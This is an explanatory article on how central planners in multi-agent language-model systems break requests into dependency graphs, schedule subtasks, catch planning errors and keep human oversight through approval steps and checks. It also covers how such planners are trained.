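# Plan-then-execute orchestration of language-model agents: central planners, dependency graphs, transparency and control

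## What is central planning of language-model agents?

Central planning is a way of organising software that contains several language models. One component receives the user's request, divides it into smaller jobs, gives each job to another component and combines the results. *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, published by The Decoder, describes a commercial example in which a lead agent analyses the user's question, works out a search strategy and launches several specialised agents that search in parallel. *InconLens* (2026), which presents a visual tool for diagnosing inconsistent behaviour in such systems, counts centralised designs among the most widely used.

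A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and lets it work towards a goal in a loop. The model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes another call or a final answer. The instructions, calls and results must all fit into the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once, so a long job can run short of space.

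### One request from start to finish

Suppose someone asks a system to arrange a trip to a conference, an example adapted from Daneshi, Patra and colleagues' *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents* with a few added details. The request goes first to the orchestrator, the central component that plans, assigns work, tracks progress and combines results. Inside it, the planner (usually a language model) lists the steps: book a flight, book a hotel, and book a taxi from the airport to the hotel. The plan doesn't specify an airline or a departure time.

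The executor, the part of the orchestrator that starts subtasks when they are ready and passes on their results, then carries out the plan. It is often ordinary code. It first assigns the flight booking to a worker, an agent that carries out one subtask, because the taxi booking needs an arrival time. The worker calls a flight-search tool, compares prices with the traveller's budget, books a seat and returns the details. The executor stores them and copies the arrival time into the instructions for the worker that books the taxi. When all the bookings are complete, the orchestrator assembles an itinerary and returns it to the user.

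Daneshi and colleagues built a similar prototype, but its plan comes from a classical planning program rather than a language model, and a single general booking agent handles flights, hotels and taxis. A monitoring module checks the outcome after each booking. It retries after simple failures and triggers a new plan if a booking clashes with the schedule or the rest of the plan.

A worker has only the information that the executor passes to it. In *AdaptOrch* (2026), a system that picks a form of orchestration to suit the task, each parallel worker has a separate context window with its own instructions and a little shared background. Workers that run in sequence also receive the outputs of the subtasks they depend on, which the system shortens to fit the window. If this removes the arrival time, the taxi worker cannot tell that it was left out.

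The names for these parts vary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists "supervisor", "manager" and "planner" as names for the orchestrator. *E³-Orch* (2026), a paper on training orchestrators by reinforcement learning, uses "executor" for what most people would call a worker.

### Three choices that come apart

"Centralised", "planned in advance" and "graph-based" are different properties that a developer can choose separately, although descriptions of these systems tend to conflate them.

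Multi-agent systems differ in which component makes the decisions. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a guide for developers, describes two patterns. In the first, a manager keeps control, calls specialist agents as tools and writes the final reply. In the second, one agent hands the conversation to another, as when a triage agent passes a customer to a billing agent, which handles the conversation from then on. In fully decentralised systems, the agents divide the work among themselves and no component controls the whole. Daneshi and colleagues place their own design between the centralised and decentralised extremes, because the planner decides that a worker will book a flight but leaves the choice of flight to the worker. If the planner had to list every carrier, departure time and layover in advance, the planning problem would be too large to handle.

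A system can have central control without an overall plan, and systems that do plan differ in when they do it. In a code example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, control returns to the supervisor each time a worker finishes, and the supervisor's model is then asked "Which agent should act next?" Control is fully central, but there is no plan beyond the next move. By contrast, *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) had a single model write a plan for a whole problem and then carry it out, with no workers to direct. *E³-Orch* falls between the two. Its orchestrator sets an intermediate milestone, plans and delegates the subtasks that lead to it, looks at the results, and then either starts another round or finishes. Developers can also write the plan before any request arrives. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reserves the word "workflow" for systems in which developers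 have fixed the path in code, and "agent" for those in which the model directs its own process.

Systems differ in how they write the plan. *Kaer* (2026), a security-focused orchestration system, and *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) both describe a central planner that produces a full plan before any work begins. *Kaer*'s planner writes an ordered list of subtasks, which the orchestrator runs strictly one after another. The enterprise system's planner writes a dependency graph, in which arrows show which subtask needs which result. Unlike a plain list, the graph shows that two subtasks can run at the same time if no path of arrows leads from one to the other. Wang and colleagues' model wrote its plan as free text, which a person can read but ordinary code cannot easily use to schedule subtasks.

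Plan-then-execute orchestration usually combines central decision-making, planning the whole task before acting, and writing the plan as a graph.

### Transparency and control

Transparency is how well an overseer can find out what a system plans to do, is doing and has done. Control is the overseer's power to change, limit or stop the system.

Anthropic's guide recommends measures for both transparency and control. Showing the agent's planning steps provides transparency, while pausing for human feedback at checkpoints and capping the number of iterations provide control. Control can exist without transparency, since a cap will stop an agent that has gone astray even if nobody knows what it was doing. A booking system that displays every step but offers no way to edit the steps or stop the system has transparency without control, so a traveller who sees it enter the wrong date can't prevent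 the payment.

According to *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), many existing systems offer little transparency or control. Users see a final answer or at best a simple linear plan, but not the intermediate results. The paper calls this outcome-based supervision and argues for replacing it with process-oriented supervision, in which people can see how subtasks depend on one another, check individual outputs and step in during both planning and execution.

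### Where the idea comes from

Breaking a task into a network of smaller ones is much older than language models. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2014) traces the idea to NOAH, a planning program from 1975. A hierarchical planner starts with a network of tasks. Some are primitive, meaning that the system can execute them directly, and others are compound. For each compound task, the planner looks up a method, which is a predefined way to replace the task with a network of smaller ones. "Reserve a hotel" might become "search for a hotel", "register", "log in" and "book". The planner repeats this until only primitive tasks remain. *HDDL* (2019), a language for describing such problems, defines task networks as partially ordered, meaning that some tasks must come before others and the rest may run in any order. A dependency graph records the same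 kind of ordering information.

The drawback was that people had to supply the recipes. The organisers of the 2000 International Planning Competition disqualified SHOP, a well-known planner of this type, because its hand-written knowledge was faulty and its plans did not solve the competition's problems. Georgievski and Aiello report that a dispute followed over whether giving a planner so much knowledge amounted to cheating. A language model removes most of that labour, since it can propose a breakdown of "arrange my trip" without anyone having written a method for trips. However, its proposal is not guaranteed to be executable, whereas a classical planner's solution is executable by definition, at least in the world as described to the planner.

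*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), one of the most influential early designs for language-model agents, does not fix a plan in advance. It prompts a model to mix written thoughts with actions and to read the result of each action before continuing. An agent normally picks an action from a set A, given a context of everything it has observed and done so far. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. Picking from L means writing a thought, which changes nothing in the outside world and only extends the context for the next choice. A thought may contain a plan, but the model can abandon it one step later. People can read these thoughts and edit them to redirect the agent, so the method offers some transparency and control without a separate planner.

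ReAct's success rates were 34 percentage points higher than those of earlier trained systems in a household text game and 10 points higher on a simulated shopping site. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, it answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 29.4% for a model that reasoned without looking anything up. One frequent fault was that the model kept repeating the same thought and action. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) also cast doubt on the explanation for ReAct's successes. It found that performance in the text game came from the close resemblance between the prompt's worked examples and the test tasks, not from interleaving thought and action.

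Planning ahead with language models is older than ReAct. Yao and colleagues describe earlier systems in which a model generated actions or plans and a separate controller chose among them or carried them out. Two designs from 2023 developed the idea in quite different ways. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) made ChatGPT the controller of a large collection of models on the Hugging Face website, each specialised in one task, such as detecting objects or generating images. These models were not agents, but later orchestrators divide the work in the same way. ChatGPT first writes a task list in which every entry has a name, a number, its inputs and a "dep" field listing the entries it depends on. One example in the prompt is a request for a new picture of a girl reading a book, based on the pose in an existing picture. Entry 0 detects the pose. Entry 1 generates the picture, lists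 0 in its "dep" field and has a placeholder that the system replaces with the pose once entry 0 has run.

ChatGPT then picks a model for each entry. The descriptions of all the candidates would not fit in its context window, so the system keeps only models of the right type and shows ChatGPT the few most downloaded. The chosen models run, in parallel where possible, and ChatGPT writes up the results for the user.

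Plan-and-Solve was far simpler and changed only the wording of a prompt. Wang and colleagues had noticed that GPT-3, when told to think step by step, skipped a necessary step in 12 of 100 arithmetic problems. They told it to devise a plan and then carry it out, and average accuracy over six sets of arithmetic problems rose from 70.4% to 72.9%. Accuracy reached 76.7% with a longer prompt that also told the model to extract the relevant numbers and take care over intermediate results. The instruction to plan accounts for 2.5 points of the 6.3-point gain, and the more detailed guidance accounts for the rest.

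*Understanding the planning of LLM agents* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) separates decomposition-first methods, which set out all the subtasks at the start, from interleaved methods, which set out only one or two at a time. HuggingGPT and Plan-and-Solve are decomposition-first, while ReAct is interleaved. Decomposition-first methods keep the subtasks closely tied to the original request, but one error can make the whole run fail unless the system can adjust the plan. Interleaved methods adapt as results come in, but over a long run the model may drift from the goal. A later survey, *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), makes the same division but calls the two groups "proactive" and "progressive".

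LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2024), which announced three plan-first designs for the company's toolkit, argued that they save time and money because the system need not consult its largest model after every action. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of agents for long tasks, reports that research has since shifted towards interleaved planning and methods that search among alternatives, because a plan made at the start of a task holds up only where the environment is predictable.

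### The advocates' case

He and colleagues make the most direct argument for central control. They argue that a central controller brings global optimisation, coherence and "clear accountability and control", and matches jobs to agents better than a fully decentralised system can. The workers are "non-proactive", meaning they act only when the controller gives them a subtask. Data flow (which outputs go to which subtasks) is explicit, and agents spend less effort messaging one another. He and colleagues conclude that the arrangement particularly suits settings where people take part in the work and need both transparency and control.

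For the conference trip, a planner that plans the flight, hotel and taxi together can keep the dates consistent, whereas three independent agents would have to exchange messages until they agreed. If the taxi arrives on the wrong day, users can check in one place which agent received which instructions.

This case is plausible, but He and colleagues take these advantages from earlier literature rather than testing them. Their user study compares two interfaces to the same kind of central planner, so it cannot show that a central planner works better than a decentralised group. A single agent is another alternative. OpenAI's guide advises developers to start with one whenever they can, on the grounds that splitting the work too early adds prompts, logs and approval points without necessarily improving anything. Anthropic likewise recommends the simplest design that will do the job.

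He et al. also acknowledge that a language model's plan may misread what the user wants, miss constraints that any specialist would know about, or contain things the model has made up. Central planning spreads such mistakes because every worker takes its instructions from the same plan. To address this, they show the user the graph, which the user can inspect and change before and during the run.

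## Why is the plan written as a graph of dependencies?

A dependency graph records which subtask needs which result, while a numbered list gives only an order. Ordinary code can therefore use the graph to work out when to start each subtask and what to pass to its worker.

LangChain added three plan-first designs to its toolkit, and they differ in how they handle dependencies between steps. The simplest writes a list of steps and runs them one at a time. Another, ReWOO, labels each result so that later steps can refer to it. To find statistics for both Super Bowl quarterbacks, it might search for the two teams (E1), identify each team's quarterback from E1 (E2 and E3), and then look up the statistics for E2 and E3 (E4 and E5). These references already form a graph, but ReWOO still runs the five steps in sequence. The third design, LLMCompiler, lists each task's dependencies and starts the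 task once they are complete. It could do the same job in three rounds, because the work on one quarterback doesn't depend on the work on the other.

Agents that decide step by step have dependencies too, but these are recorded only in the text of their context windows. In *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, Wei (2026) gives the example of an agent that must modify code before running tests. The model has to keep track of that order because the surrounding software doesn't enforce it. Wei sorted 70 open-source agent projects by their main design and found that 60% used this kind of loop, while about 5% used an explicit graph.

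### Nodes and arrows

A directed graph is a pair G = (V, E), where V is a set of nodes and E is a set of arrows, or edges. Each arrow is an ordered pair (u, v) of nodes. In a plan, the nodes are subtasks, and the arrow (u, v) means that v cannot start until u has finished. A path is a chain of arrows in which each one starts where the previous one ended, and a cycle is a path that returns to its starting point. A directed graph with no cycles is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

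Suppose a company asks an agent system to recommend one of three suppliers, and the planner writes seven subtasks:

| Node | Subtask | Minutes | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the requirements | 2 | nothing |
| 2 | Check supplier X against the requirements | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | Check supplier Y against the requirements | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | Check supplier Z against the requirements | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | Fetch exchange rates | 1 | nothing |
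| 6 | Compare the offers | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 7 | Draft the recommendation | 2 | 6 |

Here V = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7} and E = {(1,2), (1,3), (1,4), (2,6), (3,6), (4,6), (5,6), (6,7)}.

All eight arrows carry data, such as the list of requirements or the report on a supplier. *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for orchestration plans, likewise defines an arrow (u, v) to mean that v requires information produced by u. Other definitions are broader. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), which describes a system for mathematical research, allows "data or logical dependencies", and the survey *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) lists control, data and communication dependencies.

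Some arrows only fix the order. A worker that deletes old records must wait for the backup to finish, even if it uses nothing that the backup worker returns. The planner can also add an arrow between two subtasks that don't need each other's results but edit the same file, so that one finishes before the other starts and their edits don't interfere.

Both kinds of arrow make the later subtask wait, but only a data arrow determines what its worker receives. In the supplier plan, node 6 gets the reports on the suppliers but not the requirements. If the worker comparing the offers also needs the requirements, the planner has to add the arrow (1,6). This arrow would not change the order, since node 6 already waits for the checks, which wait for node 1, but without it the executor has no instruction to pass the requirements on.

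An experiment by Ren and colleagues suggests that such omissions make workflows perform worse. In workflows for 20 tasks, they used a simulator to look for one extra handoff of information between workers that would improve each workflow. Adding only these handoffs raised the average score in real runs from 3.75 to 4.15 out of 5.

He and colleagues have their planner write nodes and arrows in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. In that format, node 3 and the arrow leading to it from node 1 might look like this:

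```
{
  "id": 3,
  "task": "Check whether the offer from supplier_name meets
           every item in requirements. List any failures.",
  "agent_name": "search",
  "input": [
    {"variable": "supplier_name", "value": "Y"},
    {"variable": "requirements", "value": ""}
  ],
  "output": ["supplier_y_report"],
  "prereq": [1]
}

{
  "src_node": 1,
  "dest_node": 3,
  "src_output": "requirements",
  "dest_input": "requirements"
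}
```

The planner fills in the supplier's name, which is available in advance. It leaves the requirements blank because node 1 has not yet run, and the arrow shows which output will fill them in. The planner's instructions forbid mentioning other nodes in the "task" field, so that a worker needs only the instruction and inputs it receives. They also allow arrows only where one node's output becomes another's input. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* lets its planner use arrows more freely, both to set ordering constraints and to give instructions about what context to pass on.

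### Order and termination

A topological order is a list of all the nodes in which every arrow points forwards, so no subtask comes before something it needs. A graph has such an order exactly when it has no cycles. The supplier plan has 30 such orders. Nodes 6 and 7 must come last, the three checks can follow node 1 in any of six orders, and node 5 can go in any of five places among those four nodes. A numbered list would record only one of these orders, and a reader could not tell from it that the other 29 were possible.

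*Uno-Orchestra* (2026), a system for routing subtasks to models, rules out cycles with a format that requires every subtask to have a higher number than anything it depends on. Following the arrows always leads to higher numbers, so no path can return to its start. The numbering is also a topological order. A plain sequence is the special case in which each subtask depends on the one before it.

The absence of cycles also guarantees that the executor always has a node it can run until the plan is finished. Any finite acyclic graph has at least one node with no incoming arrows. If every node had an incoming arrow, tracing arrows backwards would eventually lead to the same node twice, which would mean there was a cycle. After the executor runs a node with no incoming arrows and crosses it off, the remaining nodes still form an acyclic graph, so another one is ready. This repeats until all n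 nodes have run. If comparing the offers also required the draft recommendation, nodes 6 and 7 would each need the other's output, and neither could run.

Wei gives guaranteed progress and a fixed number of steps as reasons to choose an acyclic graph. However, the plan finishes only if every node does. Each worker runs its own loop and may keep searching without ever returning an answer, or it may fail and have to start again. A plan with seven nodes limits the number of subtasks but not the time or compute they use, so the executor needs a separate cap on each node.

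### How quickly can the plan run?

With enough workers, every subtask can start as soon as the last result it needs arrives. Node 1 ends at minute 2, and the checks on X, Y and Z end at minutes 6, 9 and 7. The comparison must wait for the check on Y, so it runs from minute 9 to minute 12, and the recommendation is ready at minute 14. The chain 1, 3, 6, 7 determines this finishing time because it is the critical path, the path with the greatest total duration.

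A single worker would need 24 minutes to complete the seven subtasks. No number of workers can finish in under 14 minutes, so the speed-up cannot exceed 24/14, or about 1.7. *Scheduling Theory and Parallel Loops*, a lecture on parallel computing (Chen, 2025), states that any p workers need at least the total work divided by p, and at least the length of the critical path.

The critical path also shows where faster work would help. Fetching the exchange rates more quickly would not shorten the wait, because that subtask has eight minutes to spare. Speeding up the check on Y would save at most two minutes, because the check on Z would then take just as long. *LAMaS* (2026), a paper on making orchestration faster, points out that the critical path sets the waiting time, but the cost adds up over every node. Checking three suppliers at once therefore saves time without reducing the amount of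 work to pay for.

Ren and colleagues measure how well a plan suits parallel work by finding the fewest workers that achieve 99% of the possible time saving. The supplier plan needs three, one for each check. Two workers can achieve at most 80% of the saving, and only if the executor starts the checks in a good order:

| Order of checks | Worker A (node: minutes) | Worker B (node: minutes) | Finish |
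|---|---|---|---|
| Longest first | 1: 0–2; 3: 2–9; 6: 11–14; 7: 14–16 | 5: 0–1; 4: 2–7; 2: 7–11 | 16 |
| Shortest first | 1: 0–2; 2: 2–6; 3: 6–13; 6: 13–16; 7: 16–18 | 5: 0–1; 4: 2–7 | 18 |

In the slower schedule, the seven-minute check on Y doesn't start until minute 6, and worker B is idle from minute 7. The faster schedule is the best possible for two workers. Once node 1 is done, the most even split of the checks gives seven minutes to one worker and nine to the other, and the last two subtasks add five more minutes.

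Both schedules are greedy, meaning that no worker sits idle while a subtask is ready to start. Lecture notes by Chekuri and Kim (2009), *Multiprocessor Scheduling with Precedence Constraints*, prove a limit on how long any greedy schedule can take:

time ≤ total/p + critical path × (1 − 1/p)

The proof divides the schedule into periods when every worker is busy and periods when at least one is idle. Let I be the total length of the periods with an idle worker. During these periods, every ready subtask is running, so any subtask that has not started must be waiting for one of those to finish. Tracing dependencies backwards from the last subtask to finish gives a single path that has a subtask running at every moment in these periods, so the total I cannot exceed the length of the critical path.

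For the rest of the time, all p workers are busy. At least one worker is active throughout the idle periods, so at least I minutes of work are done in them. That leaves at most total − I minutes of work for the busy periods, which therefore last at most (total − I)/p. The schedule takes at most I + (total − I)/p, which equals total/p + I × (1 − 1/p). Replacing I with the length of the critical path gives the bound.

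For the supplier plan with two workers, the bound is 24/2 + 14 × 1/2 = 19 minutes. At least one worker is idle for 8 minutes in the faster schedule and 12 in the slower one, and with these values of I the formula gives exactly 16 and 18 minutes. Chen proves a simpler bound, total/p + critical path. Here it gives 26 minutes, which is longer than the 24 a single worker would need.

The tighter bound implies that a greedy schedule takes at most 2 − 1/p times as long as the best one, or 1.5 times as long with two workers. This holds even without any information about how long subtasks will take, which is useful for agents because, as Wei notes, the running time of language models varies widely and is hard to predict. An executor can start the longest check first only if it can identify that check in advance. Even when every duration is known, finding the best schedule is NP-hard, so no known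 method solves all large cases efficiently.

The factor of 2 − 1/p comes from *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (Graham, 1966). In one of the paper's examples with three processors, changing only the priority list cut the finishing time from 5 units to 3. Graham also showed that a greedy schedule can take longer after a change that ought to help, such as adding processors, shortening tasks or removing ordering constraints. For instance, removing an arrow may let a minor subtask start earlier and occupy a worker when an urgent one becomes ready. Removing unnecessary arrows from a plan therefore makes a faster schedule possible, but a greedy executor may not find it.

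These calculations leave out the time the planner takes to write the plan and the time spent passing results between workers. For a short job, this extra time could cancel out the time saved by working in parallel, which is ten minutes at most.

### Loops, branches and unknown numbers

An acyclic graph cannot directly express a loop such as "ask supplier Y for corrections until the offer is complete", because an arrow back to the earlier check would create a cycle. Every node in a plain graph runs, so it also cannot directly express a condition such as "negotiate only if two offers are close". The planner also has to specify every node in advance, so it cannot write one check per supplier if finding the suppliers is part of the job.

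*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for open mathematical problems that needs both loops and branches. One model writes a proof and another criticises it, and this loop repeats for many rounds. The proof-writing model can also request help from a panel of other models. The developers attach a condition to the arrow leading to the panel, so this branch runs only if the proof-writing model's output contains a request.

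Their software handles the loop with bounded unrolling, which makes a separate copy of the nodes for each round, up to a fixed maximum. Criticism from round 1 then goes forward to the author in round 2, so the graph stays acyclic. Developers see a single block marked for repetition instead of all the copies, which keeps the plan readable.

In the supplier plan, the planner could allow three checks of Y's offer with two requests for corrections between them. Conditions on the arrows would skip the remaining steps as soon as the offer was complete. Node 6 must not wait for a skipped check, so the executor would need a different rule for it. Wei distinguishes nodes that need all their predecessors from nodes that need any one of them. In Wei's example, an agent prepares two alternative patches for a bug, and testing can begin once either is ready.

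Unrolling requires choosing a maximum number of rounds. A low limit may stop a run that was about to succeed, while a high one makes the graph less informative. Schmitt and colleagues raised their limit from 10 rounds to 200 for their last set of preliminary tests, so a 24-hour time limit effectively replaced it. The graph was still finite, but nobody could have estimated the length of a run from it. Conditional arrows have a similar drawback because the plan shows steps that may never happen.

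A developer can also put the repetition inside a single node. Schmitt and colleagues allow a node to contain a whole agent or another graph, so "Check every supplier the search finds" can be one node, however many suppliers it finds. In the interface built by He and colleagues, users can merge part of a plan into one node that keeps the same external inputs and outputs.

Some groups of nodes cannot be merged safely. Merging nodes 1 and 6 of the supplier plan would create a cycle, because the checks depend on the result of node 1 and node 6 depends on the checks. Nodes 2, 3 and 4 can be merged without creating a cycle, but a single worker doing the three checks in turn would take 16 minutes, and the critical path would grow from 14 minutes to 23. An overseer would also see one subtask instead of three unless the interface showed what was inside it.

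The remaining option is to expand the graph later. The planner starts with a node that searches for suppliers and adds the checks once it has the results. *Uno-Orchestra* goes further and writes a new graph at every turn. The planner in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* can edit its graph during a run while keeping completed work, and *MechMath Agent Team* changes the graph after failures. Expansion handles loops, branches and unknown numbers of tasks, but it no longer guarantees that the run will end, because the planner can keep adding graphs even if each one is finite and acyclic. The orchestrator therefore also needs a limit on expansions.

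Wei proposes forbidding changes to a plan while it is running. Any new structure would need a new, numbered version, so that an investigator could match each action to the version in force at the time. Wei has neither built nor tested this design.

For systems whose plans change, Yue and colleagues distinguish between the reusable template, the graph that a particular run uses, and the trace, which records what happened. For example, a template might call for one check per supplier, the graph for a given run might contain nine checks, and the trace might show that two of them ran twice. A user who approves the plan before the search for suppliers approves the rule for creating checks without knowing how many there will be.

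## How does a language model build the graph, and how are its errors caught?

A planner usually writes the whole graph as one piece of text. The orchestrator sends it a prompt with the user's request, a catalogue of the available agents, a required format and a set of rules. Ordinary code then turns the reply into nodes and arrows. He et al. published the full prompt for their planner, which runs on GPT-4o.

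### From request to graph

The prompt begins with a list of four agents. The search agent retrieves facts from the web, the commonsense agent answers everyday questions that need no search, the math agent works with formulas and numbers, and the code agent writes and runs programs. The entries for the math and code agents also list work that the planner must not give them. The planner must split a subtask that mixes mathematics and coding into two nodes. The JSON format, eight planning rules and the user's request follow, in that order.

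One question from He and colleagues' user study asks for the distance between the birthplaces of two basketball players, the winners of the NBA's Sixth Man of the Year award in 1995 and 2023. A plan that follows the rules could look like this:

| Node | Agent | Instruction | Needs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search | Find the winner of the NBA Sixth Man of the Year award in year_a | nothing | player_a |
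| 2 | search | Find the winner of the NBA Sixth Man of the Year award in year_b | nothing | player_b |
| 3 | search | Find the city where player_a was born | 1 | city_a |
| 4 | search | Find the city where player_b was born | 2 | city_b |
| 5 | search | Find the latitude and longitude of city_a | 3 | position_a |
| 6 | search | Find the latitude and longitude of city_b | 4 | position_b |
| 7 | code | Calculate the distance in kilometres between position_a and position_b | 5, 6 | distance_km |

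The planner sets year_a to 1995 and year_b to 2023 because both years appear in the request. It must not fill in the players' names, even if the model can produce them from its training. If it did, a wrong name would enter the plan as a fact, and no worker would be assigned to check it.

Each instruction must make sense on its own, so the planner cannot refer to "the original question" or to another node. The ban on mentioning other nodes appears three times in a row, presumably because the model kept breaking it. For the math agent, the instruction must also include the exact name of every input, so the planner cannot write "total sale" for total_sales. The finished graph must have no isolated nodes and exactly one final node.

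The planner's only information about the workers comes from the catalogue, which can be misleading. The catalogue says that the math agent can compute with given numbers, so it looks like a reasonable choice for node 7. But the math agent's own prompt restricts it to addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers, and the usual formula for distances on a globe needs sines and cosines. The planner's prompt does not mention this limit.

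*Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) separates dividing the task from choosing the workers. Its planner divides the task without seeing a list of workers. A second component, the matcher, then reports how well the current pool of workers could support each subtask, without identifying individual workers. The planner uses this report to decide how agents should collaborate on each subtask, but it cannot change the division. The matcher picks the workers. A developer can therefore change the pool without rewriting the planner's prompt, but the planner may create a subtask that no worker can do.

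### Which errors can code catch?

In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined failures in four kinds of multi-agent system. They attributed 32.4% of the failures to the workers and most of the rest to the orchestrator. The orchestrator's share covers everything it does, including choosing workers during the run, so planning accounts for only part of it.

He et al. counted planning errors in 200 plans from each of three models. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the software could not parse. GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans and GPT-5-mini only 5, all of them parseable. Most of the faults were wrongly connected arrows or mismatched inputs and outputs, while the overall logic was usually sound.

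In the birthplace plan, the main kinds of error would look like this:

| Error | Example | What code can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong split | No node looks up the coordinates | An input that no node supplies |
| Missing arrow | Nothing carries city_b to node 6 | The gap, if node 6 lists city_b as an input |
| False arrow | Node 4 waits for node 3 | A cycle, or an arrow to an absent node or input, but not a needless wait |
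| Wrong agent | The commonsense agent gets node 7 | A name that is not in the catalogue, but not a lack of ability |
| Missing context | Node 3 asks only where "the player" was born | A listed input that the instruction never mentions |
| Wrong goal | The plan looks up a different award | Nothing |

Simple code checks that every arrow runs from an output listed by its source node to an input listed by its destination node, and that every blank input has an arrow to fill it. He and colleagues' format records each dependency twice, in the arrow and in the later node's "prereq" field, so code can also compare the two. To find cycles, the code crosses off nodes as they become ready and reports a cycle if nodes remain but none is ready.

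These checks would catch many of the faults found by He and colleagues, who recommend adding warnings for unconnected nodes and mismatched inputs. The graphs that Ren and colleagues generated for their benchmark had different problems. Most passed the basic structural checks, but language-model judges rejected 24 of a sample of 70, mainly because they broke the task down poorly. For a request to rescale two columns of a table, grouped by month, the graph included specific months that were not in the request. Another graph had a layer of verification subtasks that nearly duplicated the data-collection layer.

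Ren and colleagues divide the 34.3% rejection rate among six kinds of fault. Redundant, ungrounded or overly fine-grained subtasks account for 24.3 percentage points, branches that never reach the final answer for 5.0, and unnecessary waiting between independent branches for another 5.0. Requiring the generator to reach a target number of subtasks probably encouraged padding. Code can catch dead-end branches by checking that every node has a path to the single final node.

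Workflows written by developers need similar checks. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts the graph from programs written in four common agent frameworks and applies six structural tests. In their example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. Ordinary testing reveals the fault only if someone tries a normal-priority email. The tool finds the dead end without running the workflow and prints the path that leads to it.

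The tool can also check whether a sensitive action could take place without human approval. It removes all the approval nodes and searches forward from the start. If it can still reach the action, some path avoids approval. A run of such a workflow may follow only one path, so every path to the action needs an approval step. In a dependency graph every node runs, so a single approval node anywhere upstream makes a payment wait. However, data that reaches the payment node by another path is still unreviewed.

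Xavier and colleagues' checks take less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Of the 18 workflows in their test set, 27% had structural defects and 55% lacked a required human approval step, but they built the set themselves, so these figures don't measure how common such faults are in practice. The checks also have to run again if the graph changes during execution.

### Checking whether a plan makes sense

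Further checks require a statement of what each step is supposed to achieve. *Lean4Agent* (2026) gives every step preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and postconditions, which should hold afterwards. It writes them in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Node 3 of the birthplace plan might require that player_a is the name of a player and guarantee that city_a is that player's birthplace. The checker tests whether every step's preconditions will hold when it begins, and reports any step that fails along with the requirement it violates. The proof assumes that the language model carries out each step correctly, so it cannot catch a search agent that returns the wrong city.

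Other checkers learn from examples. *Agent-Oriented Planning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) trains a small neural network to predict how well a given agent would answer a given subtask, without calling the agent. If the score is too low, the planner receives predicted scores for all the agents and has to revise that part of the plan. This addresses subtasks assigned to the wrong agent, which a name check misses. *GNNVerifier* (2026) evaluates the graph together with the user's request, so it could in principle detect that a well-formed plan looks up the wrong award. It passes its findings to a component that corrects the plan. Unlike a cycle check, though, a learned checker can make mistakes.

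Detecting a fault is also easier than repairing it. He and colleagues took the 51 faulty plans from GPT-3.5 Turbo and had GPT-5.4 simulate a user's feedback on them. When the planner rewrote the whole plan, about 20 of the 51 led to a correct answer. Almost none did when it rewrote only the part that GPT-5.4 selected, because the faults were often spread across the plan.

### Training a planner

Most of the planners described so far are general-purpose models following a prompt. In *Beyond ReAct*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small models specifically to write graphs in which each node is a tool and each arrow is a data dependency.

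DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, generated the training data. Given some of the 4,535 tools in a library, it first created a complex workflow and then wrote a user request that the workflow would satisfy. Since the request might not capture everything in the workflow, DeepSeek-V3 then planned again from the request alone, and this second plan became the reference answer.

Wei, Dong and colleagues first trained versions of the Qwen3 model with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to imitate 3,000 reference plans. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes plans, receives a numerical reward for each and becomes more likely to write plans like those that scored well. They left out requests that the model always or never solved, since these would teach it little.

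The reward is −10 for invalid syntax or a cycle, and −2 for a graph with disconnected parts. Any other plan earns 5 × F1, plus a bonus of 5 if it matches the reference exactly. F1 combines precision P, the share of the planner's arrows that are in the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's arrows that the planner found:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Suppose the reference has six arrows, and the planner gets five of them right but adds a false one. Precision and recall are both 5/6, so F1 is 0.83 and the reward is about 4.2, compared with 10 for a perfect plan.

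The results on 500 easy and 500 hard requests were:

| Planner | Easy: tools (F1) | Easy: arrows (F1) | Easy: exact match | Hard: tools (F1) | Hard: arrows (F1) | Hard: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.929 | 0.779 | 63.5% | 0.856 | 0.464 | 9.8% |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.949 | 0.815 | 64.4% | 0.897 | 0.491 | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.770 | 0.643 | 51.1% | 0.814 | 0.414 | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, imitation only | 0.983 | 0.899 | 78.1% | 0.910 | 0.657 | 29.5% |
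| Qwen3-8B, both stages | 0.984 | 0.906 | 80.3% | 0.904 | 0.659 | 31.9% |

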